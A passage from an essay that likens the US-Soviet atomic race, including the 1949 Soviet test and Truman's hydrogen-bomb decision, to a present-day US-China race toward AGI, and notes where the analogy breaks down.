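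The lead also turned out to be shorter than Washington thought. American intelligence considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949, helped by secrets that Klaus Fuchs and other spies had stolen from the Manhattan Project. That autumn, Truman's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, but Truman responded to the Soviet test by ordering the work to go ahead in January 1950.

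The comparison has limits. China is months behind the United States in AI, whereas Germany was years behind in 1944, so Americans who fear China today have better grounds than the physicists turned out to have. On the other hand, an atomic bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it, so a country that won that race could take its time over what to do next, while the winner of a race to AGI might not have that choice.
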